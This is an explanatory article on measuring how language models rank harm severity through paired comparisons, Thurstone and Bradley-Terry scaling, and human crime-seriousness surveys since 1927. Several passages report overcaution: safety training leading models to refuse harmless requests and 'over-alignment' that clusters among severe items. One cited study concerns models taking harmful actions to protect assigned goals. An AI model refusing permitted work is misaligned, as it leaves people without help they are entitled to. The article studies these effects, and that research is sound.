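# Auditing how language models rank the severity of harms by paired comparison

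## What a severity audit measures and why it compares harms in pairs

A severity audit measures which harms a language model treats as worse than others. A language model is a program that continues text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. When a model gives advice, moderates a forum or carries out tasks, its output ranks some harms above others, even if nobody wrote that ranking down. An auditor shows the model two harms at a time, asks which is worse, and repeats the question over many pairs. The auditor then fits a scale to the choices, which gives each harm a number for its severity relative to the others. Thurstone used this method in 1927, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, to scale crimes by how serious university students judged them to be.

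An auditor might ask a model which of two cases is worse. In case A, a man poisons a colleague's coffee, meaning to kill him, but the colleague knocks the cup over and never learns of it. In case B, a careful driver, sober and within the speed limit, kills a cyclist who swerved into her path. If the model answers A, that shows only that A came out as worse with this wording and with the cases in this order. The auditor cannot yet tell how far A ranks above B, whether the model would choose B if it came first, or where burglary and blackmail would rank. More answers can settle these points, but not what "worse" meant, because that depends on the question.

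### Harm, wrong and seriousness

A severity judgment is about how bad a harm is relative to other harms, and "bad" covers at least two things. Harmfulness is the damage an act does to its victims, and wrongfulness is the moral blame the act deserves. Case B is more harmful because the driver ended a life, though the driver deserves little or no blame. Case A is more wrongful because the poisoner deserves a great deal of blame, despite having done no damage. Criminologists use "seriousness" for the overall badness of an offence as people judge it. Akdeniz (2020), in *What Makes a Crime Serious?*, describes it as an accepted norm in the field that seriousness reflects the judgment of ordinary citizens, not an objective quality of the offence.

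How people weigh wrongfulness and harmfulness depends on the offence. Warr (1989), in *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?*, surveyed Dallas residents and found that seriousness followed wrongfulness for crimes they saw as more wrong than harmful, and harmfulness for crimes they saw as more harmful than wrong. A substantial minority saw no differences in moral gravity between crimes and judged seriousness by harm alone. The weighting also varies between groups of respondents. *Public Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime*, a Belgian survey with 1,278 responses, found the public more moralist than consequentialist. Alter, Kernochan and Darley (2007), in *Transgression Wrongfulness Outweighs its Harmfulness as a Determinant of Sentence Severity*, found that Princeton undergraduates relied more on wrongfulness than on harmfulness when they proposed sentences. Among the Turkish students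 Akdeniz surveyed, harmfulness predicted an offence's seriousness as well as wrongfulness did.

An auditor who asks a model "which is more serious?" lets the model decide how to weigh damage and blame. That may be the right choice, especially if the human survey used for comparison asked the same question. But if the model and the people surveyed then disagree, the auditor cannot tell from the answers alone whether they disagree about how much damage the act does or how much blame it deserves.

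Judgements of how wrong an act is differ from judgements of how much blame the person deserves. Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008) used short scenarios that varied whether a person wanted to cause harm, believed that harm would follow, and actually caused it. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the partner either gets a burned hand or happens to let go. One group of subjects rated how wrong the behaviour was and another rated how much blame the person deserved. The outcome explained 3% of the variation in wrongness and 22% of the variation in blame, and the two ratings differed most on failed attempts. A failed attempt should still outrank an accident on both questions, because the factors' effects were roughly additive and belief alone explained 50% of the variation in blame. Asking about blame instead of wrongness therefore narrows the gap between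 the poisoner and the driver but doesn't close it. That change would appear on a fitted scale even if the ranking stayed the same, so the auditor has to use one wording for every pair, model and human respondent.

Borg, Hermann and Bilsky (2022), in *The perceived seriousness of crimes*, point out that respondents who must also rate wrongfulness and harm may judge seriousness more analytically than they otherwise would. An auditor can avoid this with a model by asking each question in a fresh conversation, so that nothing carries over from earlier questions.

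### Choices rather than ratings

Rating each harm from 1 to 10 takes fewer questions than comparing harms in pairs, and surveys of crime seriousness typically use a similar method, but the ratings can bunch together at the top of the scale. Borg and colleagues analysed a survey of the German city of Pforzheim in which 12 of the 14 offences averaged above 6 on a scale that stopped at 7. Snatching a handbag scored 6.85 and assault 6.87. The questionnaire left out murder, rape and arson because its designers expected too little variation in the answers, but a severity audit should be able to distinguish between those harms.

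People also use the numbers differently. In the same survey, respondents aged 60 and over gave an average rating of 6.65, while those under 40 gave an average of 6.17. Older people may consider crime worse, or they may give high ratings more readily, and we can't tell which from the ratings. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied people who scored AI-generated images for harm from 0 to 4. Some demographic groups distinguished unsafe images from safe ones about as well as the others did, but their higher scores were less reliable signs of greater severity, as judged by trained raters.

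A rating also depends on what the rater compares the item with. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* describes nine experiments in which people gave a humiliating prank immorality ratings at least as high as those for a war crime involving murder. This absurd result disappeared under magnitude estimation, in which people judge how many times greater one item is than a reference item.

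Language models also have trouble with numeric scales. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked several models to score texts from 1 to 9 and found that the scores clustered on a few values. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of a set of political advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. The scores clustered on different values for different models, and even models from the same family often agreed only moderately.

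Asking judges to choose between two items avoids much of this, because they don't need a shared unit. If one judge is harsher than another by the same amount about everything, their ratings will differ but they will still make the same choices, because the extra harshness applies equally to both items and cancels out. This general tendency to judge things more or less harmful is called rater leniency, and a major reason to use pairs is to keep it separate from the ranking. Pina-Sánchez and Gosling (2022) prefer Thurstone's method for scaling criminal sentences on similar grounds, because a subject can say which sentence is more severe without quantifying the difference.

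Paired comparisons can also reveal that a model's severity judgments are inconsistent. A model can call fraud worse than burglary, burglary worse than arson, and arson worse than fraud. This breaks transitivity, the requirement that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. An auditor who collected one rating per harm could never find such a cycle, because numerical ratings can always be put in order.

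Still, the evidence that pairs give better scales is weaker for models than for people. Licht and colleagues found that pair choices beat plain scores, but that scores did as well or better when weighted by the model's probabilities. (If a model gives 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, its weighted score is 7.4.) Their texts were campaign advertisements, statements in congressional hearings and survey answers about immigration, so it is unclear whether the result carries over to harms. An auditor who can see the probabilities and cares only about the finished scale might reasonably use weighted scores, but testing for circular rankings requires pairs.

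Comparing items in pairs also takes more judgments than rating them one at a time. A list of n items makes n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 171 for the 19 offences on Thurstone's list and 4,950 for a list of 100. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the count, so auditors of long lists have to sample pairs. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which ranks texts by how certain they sound, allotted 10 or 25 comparisons to each text, then ran a second round on texts that ranked close together in the first.

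A forced choice can hide what a respondent thinks, which may matter more than the work it requires. Thurstone told his students to underline one crime in every pair even if they had to guess. An even split can then mean that two harms are equally bad or that they can't be compared. With a model, it can also mean that the model always picks the option that comes first and the auditor showed both orders. Letting respondents answer "equal" helps identify harms they consider equally bad, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* uses a scaling model that allows ties, but neither identifies harms that can't be compared. Choices also can't show how severe a respondent considers any harm in absolute terms, for the same reason that leniency cancels out. A model that treated every item as trivial could give the same answers as one that treated every item as an atrocity. Paired comparisons can establish relative consensus,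 which is agreement on the ranking of harms, but another kind of question is needed to establish absolute consensus, which is agreement on how severe each harm is.

### Where a model's answers come from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. To produce a reply, the software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this random selection, called sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

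An auditor therefore has two ways to record a choice. One is to sample many replies and count them. The other, an answer-token reading, skips the reply. The auditor looks up the probabilities of the labels "A" and "B" at the point where the answer would begin and computes

P(A is worse) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

If "A" has probability 0.60 and "B" has 0.20, the result is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) calls the two methods the sampling view and the logit view. The logit view needs no repeated sampling and no one to interpret the replies, but it ignores any third response. In the example, the other 0.20 of probability is left out, even if most of it belonged to the first word of "I can't answer that".

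These probabilities result from several stages of training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model may follow a question with another question as readily as with an answer, so an auditor has to write the comparison as a text that "A" or "B" would naturally complete. In post-training, developers train the model further on example conversations and on feedback about which replies are better, until it reliably behaves like an assistant. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful output, and its most visible result is refusal, a reply that declines the request. Safety training also uses human severity ratings, and Mishra and colleagues warn that biases in how raters use the scale can affect the training and make the model overly cautious, for example by leading it to refuse harmless requests.

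Refusals are a problem for an audit because they are unlikely to be random. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) ranked extracts from Swiss court rulings by severity and found that over-alignment, roughly safety training carried too far, clustered sharply among the most severe. If a model declines to compare the worst harms, the top of its scale will be based on very few choices. How often models refuse depends on the task. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that a range of models gave valid yes-or-no answers to scenarios of assault, fraud and burglary more than 95% of the time.

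### The three questions of an audit

A severity audit measures whether a model ranks harms consistently, whether its rankings match people's, and whether safety training changed where particular harms rank. Each of these measurements needs different evidence.

Testing whether a ranking is stable requires only one model. The auditor reverses the order of the options, rewords the question, looks for cycles (A worse than B, B worse than C, C worse than A), and checks how much of the ranking stays the same. If little does, there is not much of an ordering to compare with anything else. Measuring agreement with people also requires human answers to the same question about the same harms. The auditor has to choose which people to compare the model with, because the Belgian and Turkish results differ.

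The question about training is the most demanding because it requires versions of the same model from before and after training. If an assistant ranks fraud strangely low, the cause may be safety training, but it may equally be the text the base model learned from. Comparing the two versions shows only that a harm's rank changed. To call that change a distortion, the auditor has to choose a reference ranking, such as one from a human survey, and show that training caused a shift away from it. Safety training could just as well bring a harm closer to where people rank it.

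All three questions assume that a model has an implicit ordering of harms, meaning that its choices behave as if they came from a ranked list. Someone who knew the ranking could predict most of the model's choices, including ones not yet collected. Jaipersaud and Creager infer a model's preferences from its responses, drawing on the way economists infer a shopper's preferences from purchases. Finding such an ordering does not imply that a list exists inside the model, that the model cares about anyone's injuries, or that it holds values as a person does. It also does not establish whether the model would act on the ordering when nobody is asking it to compare harms.

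Researchers have so far tried the parts of such an audit separately. Jaipersaud and Creager fitted a harm-severity scale to the forced choices of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and criminologists have been building scales from human judgments since Thurstone. Several other projects have models grade crimes for other purposes. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment* has a model compare the Swiss extracts in pairs, about 12 comparisons for each, to pick out the 100 most severe. Its rubric puts explicit and graphic detail first, so the ranking largely reflects the researchers' own idea of severity. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* varies each crime over four levels of severity but does not compare one crime with another. Halford and Webster (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to evaluate police threats, risk and harm*, examined the chatbot as an aid to police assessments. No published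 study appears to have taken an offence list from the criminological surveys and run it through one model at successive stages of training, which would be the most direct way to find out how safety training affects the order.

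## How choices between pairs become a severity scale

Thurstone gave an example in which 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55% call B worse than crime C. He argued that A is much further from B than B is from C. A scale also has to show how much further. Subtracting 50 from each percentage gives gaps of 40 and 5, which would make the first gap eight times the second. But this method would understate large gaps, because percentages stop at 100 and severity has no such limit.

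### The law of comparative judgment

Someone who compares the same two crimes on several occasions may give different answers, so *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone) treats a crime's apparent severity as varying from one judgment to the next. It describes each item with two numbers. The scale value, μ, is the item's mean apparent severity, and the dispersion, σ, is the standard deviation of its apparent severity.

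A judge who compares A with B perceives both with some error and picks whichever seems worse at that moment. In other words, the judge picks A if A's apparent severity minus B's is above zero. If both perceptions follow normal curves, so does this difference. Its mean is μA − μB, and its standard deviation is

σAB = √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB).

Here r is the correlation between the two errors. A judge in a lenient mood sees both crimes as milder than usual, which makes r positive. Contrast makes it negative, because a crime that seems unusually bad can make the one beside it seem milder.

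The probability that the judge picks A is the share of the difference's curve that lies above zero:

P(A is worse) = Φ((μA − μB) / σAB),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The auditor can estimate the left-hand side from the choices and wants the distance on the right. Reversing the formula gives the law of comparative judgment:

μA − μB = zAB × σAB,

where zAB is the z-score of the observed proportion, the number at which Φ equals that proportion. A proportion of 50% has a z-score of 0, and 84% has a z-score of about 1.

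The law has too many unknowns to use in this form, because each pair could have its own r. Thurstone listed five cases, most of which simplify it by adding assumptions. In Case V, the simplest, all the dispersions are equal and the errors are uncorrelated. σAB is then the same for every pair, so the auditor can use it as the unit of the scale, and the law shrinks to

μA − μB = zAB.

The z-score of 90% is 1.28 and that of 55% is 0.13, so the gap between A and B is about ten times the gap between B and C.

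Thurstone justified the normal curve for a single judge by making it part of the scale's definition. The scale doesn't exist apart from the judgments, so he was free to space it in whatever way makes the errors normal. The definition doesn't guarantee that one spacing works for all the items at once, but that can be tested against the data.

### Three harms, worked through

Suppose respondents judge assault worse than fraud in 70% of choices, fraud worse than shoplifting in 90%, and assault worse than shoplifting in 95%. The table gives the z-score for each row's harm against each column's. A harm scores zero against itself.

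| | Assault | Fraud | Shoplifting | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 0 | 0.52 | 1.64 | 0.72 |
| Fraud | −0.52 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| Shoplifting | −1.64 | −1.28 | 0 | −0.98 |

The row averages are the scale values. Adding 0.98 to each puts shoplifting at zero, fraud at 1.23 and assault at 1.70.

Averaging is necessary because the z-scores don't quite add up. The step from shoplifting to fraud plus the step from fraud to assault comes to about 1.8, but the direct comparison of assault with shoplifting gives 1.64. Averaging spreads this discrepancy equally over the three gaps, moving each by about 0.05. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, note that the result is the least-squares solution, meaning the scale values whose gaps fit the z-scores with the smallest total squared error.

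To test the fit, the auditor converts the fitted gaps back into proportions and compares them with the observed choices. The gap of 0.47 between assault and fraud predicts that respondents will choose assault 68% of the time, and they chose it 70% of the time. The prediction for fraud over shoplifting is 89%, against an observed 90%, and for assault over shoplifting it is 96%, against an observed 95%. The scale therefore reproduces the choices well.

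With three harms this is a weak test, since two gaps have to account for only three proportions. It gets stricter as the list grows. A scale for n items has only n−1 free values, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, so in Thurstone's study 18 numbers had to account for the proportions of all 171 pairs. If respondents' choices run in a circle, with A judged worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no set of scale values can reproduce them.

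### When some harms are vaguer than others

Equal dispersions are a strong assumption. "Assault" may bring to mind anything from a shove to a near-fatal beating, while "shoplifting" covers a narrower range, so judgments of assault will probably vary more.

In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone worked out what happens when dispersions differ. He imagined three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, each with one and a half times the dispersion of the one before. He spaced them so that 71% of judgments favour B over A and 71% favour C over B. Case V would make the two gaps equal, but the gap between B and C is actually one and a half times the gap between A and B.

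The same problem shows up in Thurstone's crime data. He first fitted the scale with equal dispersions, then estimated a separate dispersion for each offence. Seduction came out 0.71 above forgery. With equal dispersions, that gap predicts that 76% of students will call seduction worse. With the separate estimates, 0.44 for seduction and 0.61 for forgery, the prediction is 83%, close to the observed 82%. He reported that predictions for other pairs were occasionally off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

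Researchers who scale the choices of language models have used both versions. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) fitted a mean and a dispersion to each of 144 scenarios. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) scaled 500 concepts from 12,500 comparisons and fixed every dispersion at 1. Fixing the dispersions leaves fewer numbers to estimate, which helps when each item has few comparisons. This is safer if the auditor writes the items at a similar level of detail, for example "punches a stranger, breaking his nose" instead of "assault".

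### What the choices cannot fix

The zero point is arbitrary because the formulas use only differences between scale values, so adding 5 to every value doesn't change any prediction. Thurstone set zero at vagrancy, the offence his students judged least serious. If a scale puts shoplifting at zero, that doesn't mean anyone thinks shoplifting is harmless.

The unit is arbitrary too. In the Case V formula above, it is the standard deviation of the difference between two perceptions, so a 90% majority equals 1.28 units. Thurstone also used the standard deviation of the perceptions of a single item, which makes the same majority equal 1.81. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) sets the unit so that a 75% majority equals 1 and a 90% majority equals 1.90.

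Tsukida and Gupta compare such scales to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which also have an arbitrary zero and unit. In the example, the gap between fraud and shoplifting is 2.6 times the gap between assault and fraud, whatever the zero and unit. Ratios of the scale values themselves depend on the arbitrary zero, so an auditor can't conclude from 1.70 and 1.23 that assault is 1.4 times as bad as fraud. The auditor also can't subtract one model's scale values from another's without first linking the two scales.

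The unit also depends on how much the respondents disagree. The more they agree, the longer the scale is relative to its unit. Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, adopted a measure of agreement based on this relationship. If two groups rank crimes identically but the members of one agree more with each other, that group's scale will be longer, though its members may not see bigger differences between the crimes.

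### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve, which has almost the same S shape. Zermelo devised it in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). If uA and uB are the scale values,

P(A is worse) = e^uA / (e^uA + e^uB) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uA − uB)).

Solving this for the distance gives uA − uB = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. For a 90% majority, the odds are 9 to 1 and the distance is ln 9, or about 2.20.

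Averaging log-odds instead of z-scores in the three-harm example puts fraud at 2.16 and assault at 2.98. These values are larger than the z-score ones only because the unit is different. On both scales, assault is 1.38 times as far from shoplifting as fraud is. The predicted proportions are 69%, 90% and 95%, slightly closer to the observed ones than Case V's. This is no reason to prefer either model, because the example's three percentages are invented.

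To compare the curves, Tsukida and Gupta give them the same variance by multiplying the log-odds by 0.55. A 60% majority then gives a distance of 0.25 under Case V and 0.22 under Bradley-Terry. The distances match at about 96%, and above that Bradley-Terry gives larger ones, with 2.53 against 2.33 at 99% and 3.81 against 3.09 at 99.9%. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk treat the choice between the models as a matter of preference. That is reasonable for harms of similar severity, but if a language model picks murder as worse than shoplifting 999 times in 1,000, the distance between them depends considerably on the choice of curve.

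### Sampling error and unanimous pairs

A proportion from a limited number of answers is only an estimate, and so is its z-score. If N is the number of independent answers to a pair, the standard error of z is approximately

√(p(1 − p) / N) / φ(z),

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. With 100 answers the standard error is 0.13 at a proportion of 50%, 0.21 at 95% and 0.37 at 99%. The error grows because the tail of the normal curve is thin, so a small change in the proportion there moves z a long way. Trynes gives an example from the psychologist Allen Edwards: going from 50% to 51% raises z by 0.025, but going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.272.

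These errors help show whether a misfit could be due to chance. In the three-harm example, the direct and indirect distances from shoplifting to assault differed by 0.16. With 100 answers per pair, the standard error of that difference is about 0.30, so chance could easily explain it. Thurstone suggested giving more weight to more precise pairs. By his formula, a pair at 50% should count nearly three times as much as a pair at 95%.

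Unanimous pairs are a worse problem, because the z-score and the log-odds of 100% are both infinite. If the model picks murder as worse than shoplifting all 100 times, the auditor knows that the gap is large but not how large.

Unanimous pairs are common when a list runs from trivial harms to grave ones. Trynes had New Zealand students and soldiers compare 10 crimes, and 16 of the 45 pairs were unanimous. Everyone in the analysis judged murder worse than eight of the other crimes, and 91% judged it worse than rape. She left out the unanimous pairs and built the scale from the remaining differences between neighbouring crimes, so murder's position rested entirely on its comparison with rape. Two of her subgroups had too few usable pairs to complete a scale.

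Leaving out unanimous pairs also biases the scale, because it discards the evidence for the largest gaps. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated 1,000 experiments with known scale values and found that leaving out these pairs made the fitted distances too short.

Another remedy is to move half a vote to the losing side, so that 100 to 0 becomes 99.5 to 0.5. The distance is then finite, but it grows with the number of times the auditor asked. For a unanimous pair, it is 1.64 after 10 answers, 2.58 after 100 and 3.29 after 1,000.

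Many analysts prefer maximum likelihood, which finds the scale values that make the whole set of observed choices most probable. It accounts for the number of answers to each pair, and it can use a unanimous pair without assigning that pair its own distance. Tsukida and Gupta recommend it and write that the other comparisons keep the scale values from becoming infinite. That is true only if, however the auditor divides the harms into two groups, some harm in each group beats some harm in the other at least once. Ford proved this condition in 1957, and Fang and colleagues describe it. A harm that wins every comparison breaks the condition, and its fitted value is infinite. Trynes's data satisfy the condition because the milder crime won some votes in every pair of neighbours on her scale.

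If the condition fails, the auditor can add a prior, a starting assumption that very large distances between harms are unlikely, which gives every harm a finite value. In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, maximum likelihood alone overestimated distances when there were few observers, and a prior reduced this bias. But the prior partly determines how far the worst harm lies above the rest, so the auditor should report how that distance changes under a different prior.

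An even better approach is to compare murder with rape and kidnapping more often than with shoplifting, so that the scale doesn't rely on unanimous pairs. However, errors build up along the chain of comparisons, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found wider confidence intervals for items further from the reference point.

### What spread means in people and in a model

The law needs respondents to vary, and people and models vary for different reasons.

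Thurstone derived the law for one judge who compares the same pairs many times, but his crime data came from 266 students who judged each pair once. A 90% majority therefore meant that nine in ten students gave the same answer, and the spread in answers came largely from disagreement among students. Thurstone called extending the law from one judge to a group a weak point in his argument. The extension requires the students' views of each offence to cluster around an average. A campus split evenly between those who thought adultery grave and those who thought it trivial would not meet that requirement.

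When the respondent is one model rather than a group, the spread in its answers comes from sampling, the auditor's choice of wordings and the order of the options. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes the variation between repeated runs of one model as noise around a single fixed judgment, unlike the variation between people, which reflects real differences of interpretation.

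Sampling noise depends partly on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the software picks a token. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, the log-odds double, which turns a 70% preference for one answer label into 84%. If the auditor asks each pair in one fixed wording and order, every Bradley-Terry distance also doubles, even though the model hasn't changed. At 0, the software always picks the likeliest token, so every pair is unanimous and the auditor gets a ranking but no distances.

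The ranking is much less sensitive to temperature. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reran an experiment on country preferences with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at five temperatures below 1.0. At each one, countries moved an average of at most 0.54 places out of 15 from their ranks at 1.0.

Two models set to the same temperature can have very different amounts of noise in their responses. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) measured the variety of responses in a word-association task at a temperature of 2. Mistral scored 33.8 and Qwen 2.6, compared with 38.4 for people. A model like Qwen would produce many unanimous pairs and a very long scale simply because its first choice is much more probable than the rest.

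Reading the probability of the answer token directly avoids sampling error. When *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used this method, an identical prompt gave identical values every time. The method also avoids most of the trouble with unanimous pairs, because the auditor can read a probability of 99.99% instead of counting 100 identical answers. But the reading describes only one prompt. Sampling 1,000 answers to that prompt also measures the probability precisely but doesn't show how the model would answer a reworded question. To estimate the error in a scale that should hold across wordings, the auditor has to use many wordings and treat each wording, not each answer, as an observation.

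The wording of a question also affects the spread of people's judgments. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone recalled a study that asked people to compare pairs of nationalities in five ways, ranging from which one they would rather associate with to which one they would rather have their sister marry. The proportions choosing each nationality differed considerably across the five questions, but the rank orders were essentially the same.

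Order is harder to interpret. Suppose that a language model calls assault worse than fraud 95% of the time when assault comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. The average is 70%, so Case V gives a distance of 0.52, the same as if the language model had chosen assault 70% of the time in both orders. A Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for position, like the term for home advantage in sports, separates the effect of coming first from the difference in severity. It estimates that the language model would choose assault 80% of the time without the advantage of position, so averaging the proportions understated the gap between the two harms.

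*Utility Engineering* (2025) defends averaging on the ground that models express indifference in a forced choice through order effects. A model that always picks the first option then gets a distance of zero, which is sensible if it ranks neither harm as worse. In the assault example, though, the model leans towards assault overall, and its tendency to pick the first option partly hides this.

A distance of 1.28 on Thurstone's scale thus reflects a majority of nine students in ten. On a model's scale, the same distance might come from a model that gives one answer a 90% probability in every prompt, or from one that is certain in every prompt but reverses its answer in a tenth of the wordings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) adds up wins over prompt variants, both orders of each pair and repeated samples, and the totals alone can't distinguish these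 cases. An auditor can add up separate counts for each wording and order later, but can't recover them from the totals.

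## What people say: surveys of crime seriousness since 1927

An auditor needs human rankings to check whether a model ranks harms the way people do. Researchers have collected such rankings since 1927, nearly always for crimes. People agree on much of the order, though how much depends on which crimes are listed and how the researcher measures agreement.

### Thurstone's students

Thurstone paired each of 19 offences with every other, making 171 pairs, and gave the list to 266 students at the University of Chicago. The offences ranged from vagrancy, libel and bootlegging to kidnapping, rape and homicide. He handed out brief definitions because some students in a trial run hadn't known all the terms. No more than five students skipped any one pair.

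The students ranked vagrancy as the least serious offence and rape as the most serious. They placed all four sex offences on the list (rape, seduction, abortion and adultery) above every property offence, so they considered adultery worse than burglary, embezzlement or larceny. Thurstone wrote that a group's judgments might be quite wrong by some objective standard. He mainly wanted to show that a researcher could measure such emotionally loaded opinions at all.

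The order at the top is less clear. When the students compared homicide directly with rape, 56% called homicide worse, but the finished scale puts rape higher. This can happen because a scale value averages an offence's results against all the others, and rape scored higher overall against the remaining offences. Thurstone thought unreliable data might explain the discrepancy, which is possible, since 56% of 266 students is only about two standard errors from an even split.

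The results against minor offences are also fragile. Nearly everyone will call both rape and homicide worse than vagrancy, and at such extreme proportions a small shift changes the z-score a lot. In a group of 266 students, the difference between 98% and 99% is fewer than three people. A few careless answers about vagrancy could therefore help decide whether rape or homicide ranks higher on the scale. An auditor who wants to know which of two grave harms a model ranks higher should look at the direct comparison as well as the scale.

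### Which offences moved

Coombs (1967), in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*, repeated Thurstone's study with American students. According to the review by Trynes, his ranking largely agreed with Thurstone's, but rape had dropped to second place and the other sex offences had fallen relative to crimes against property and against the person. Krus and colleagues found in 1977 that the sex offences were still falling.

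In *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, Borg (1988) had 80 West German students compare 10 offences and obtained a scale quite similar to both earlier ones. Any difference from the American results could therefore reflect the country as well as the date. Trynes notes that many of the students had only a vague idea of what libel, forgery and counterfeiting were, and that they didn't regard adultery as a crime.

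The closest repeat came in 1998, when Mark Stone gave Thurstone's original pairs and definitions to 260 college students. Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, reports a correlation of 0.51 between the 1927 scale values and the new ones. Bootlegging and seduction had both fallen. The change for bootlegging is unsurprising because Thurstone's students answered during Prohibition. Homicide was now at the top, as it had been in Coombs's study, and vagrancy was still at the bottom.

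Stone calls the similarity remarkable and concludes that the ranking has not changed substantially. A correlation of 0.51 is weak support for this. The 1927 values account for about a quarter of the variation in the 1998 values, and with only 19 offences the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.07 to 0.78. Stone also notes that nearly all the offences fell inside the 95% limits on his plot, but those limits are wide when the correlation is weak, so an offence's value can change a lot without falling outside them.

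None of these studies can establish why an offence moved on the scale. A paired-comparison scale records only relative positions, so adultery will fall if people become more tolerant of it or less tolerant of everything else. Thurstone and Stone both set vagrancy at zero, so if opinions about vagrancy alone had changed, every other offence would appear to have moved.

Trynes studied 78 New Zealanders and left out seduction, abortion and adultery because she considered them matters of morality more than of crime. The resulting order of her 10 offences, from least to most serious, was cannabis possession and use, receiving stolen property, theft, burglary, arson, aggravated assault, kidnapping, manslaughter, rape and murder. Some adjacent offences were nearly tied, with 52% calling rape worse than manslaughter and 52% calling kidnapping worse than aggravated assault.

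Her respondents were also very consistent. With 10 offences, one person's choices can contain up to 40 cycles of three offences, and someone who answers at random will average 30. About 95% of her respondents had at most one. Only about half of Coombs's students were comparably consistent, but he used a longer list. Trynes also told her respondents to be consistent, gave them an example and let them check their answers, so her result is probably close to the best that people can do.

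In *Measuring Perceptions of Crime Severity*, Shao and Crano (2026) built a new Thurstone scale from the choices of 227 people with an average age of 42. They drew their nine offences from American crime statistics instead of Thurstone's list, so their scale is more current but can't directly extend the comparison with 1927.

### Magnitude estimation and the National Survey of Crime Severity

Most of what researchers know about how serious the general public considers different crimes comes from a different method. In 1964 the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang wanted to weight crimes by their seriousness, because the FBI's crime index counted a murder and a car theft as one crime each. Their 141 descriptions of offences would have made 9,870 pairs, so they used magnitude estimation, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens had developed in the 1950s. The researcher gives one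 item a number, and respondents give every other item a number in proportion to it. If the reference item is 10 and another seems twice as bad, the answer is 20. The scale has no upper limit, so the answers needn't bunch at the top.

Sellin and Wolfgang's respondents were students, police officers and juvenile court judges, but Wolfgang later led a national survey. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics published the results in 1985 as *The National Survey of Crime Severity*. Between July and December 1977, interviewers approached 59,431 adults and got answers from 51,623. The interviewers told each person that stealing a bicycle parked on the street scored 10, then read out about 25 other acts to score. Twelve versions of the questionnaire together covered 204 acts, all illegal in at least one state.

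The researchers averaged the answers and divided them by the value for a theft of $1. The table shows some of the resulting scores.

| Act | Score |
|---|---|
| Planting a bomb in a public building, killing 20 people | 72.1 |
| Planting a bomb in a public building, killing one person | 43.9 |
| Knowingly polluting a city's water supply, killing 20 people | 39.1 |
| Running a narcotics ring | 33.8 |
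| Rape with no other physical injury | 25.8 |
| Killing someone by reckless driving | 19.5 |
| Taking a $10,000 bribe as a legislator | 16.9 |
| Trying to shoot someone dead with a gun that misfires | 16.4 |
| Breaking into a home and stealing $1,000 | 9.6 |
| Picking a pocket of $100 | 4.4 |
| Carrying an illegal knife | 2.4 |
| Smoking marijuana | 1.4 |
| Playing truant under the age of 16 | 0.2 |

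According to the Bureau, a score of 20 means that the public considers a crime twice as serious as one that scores 10. The evidence for this comes mostly from thefts, the only offences with an objective size to check the answers against. Average ratings of thefts closely followed the formula

rating = 21.88 × (value in dollars)^0.27,

so a theft of ten times as much money seemed about 1.9 times as serious. Stevens and others had found similar power functions for loudness and many other sensations. Nobody can check in the same way whether rape is really 2.7 times as serious as breaking into a home and stealing $1,000.

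The raw answers cast doubt on whether people were judging ratios accurately. Thefts of $10 received an average rating of 38, nearly four times the 10 assigned to the theft of a bicycle, although few bicycles can have been worth less than $10. Many respondents evidently didn't keep the reference in mind. The published scores avoid this problem only by using a different reference, the theft of $1, which no one rated and whose value comes from the formula. If everyone used larger numbers than the interviewer intended, the ratios between the other acts could still be right, but we can't tell from the survey whether that happened.

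The scale's zero point is also doubtful. Interviewers told respondents to give a zero to anything they did not consider a crime, but the analysts changed every zero to 1 because they used the geometric mean, which becomes zero if any score is zero. Trynes cites critics who argue that magnitude estimation never had a true zero, which would make statements like "twice as serious" meaningless.

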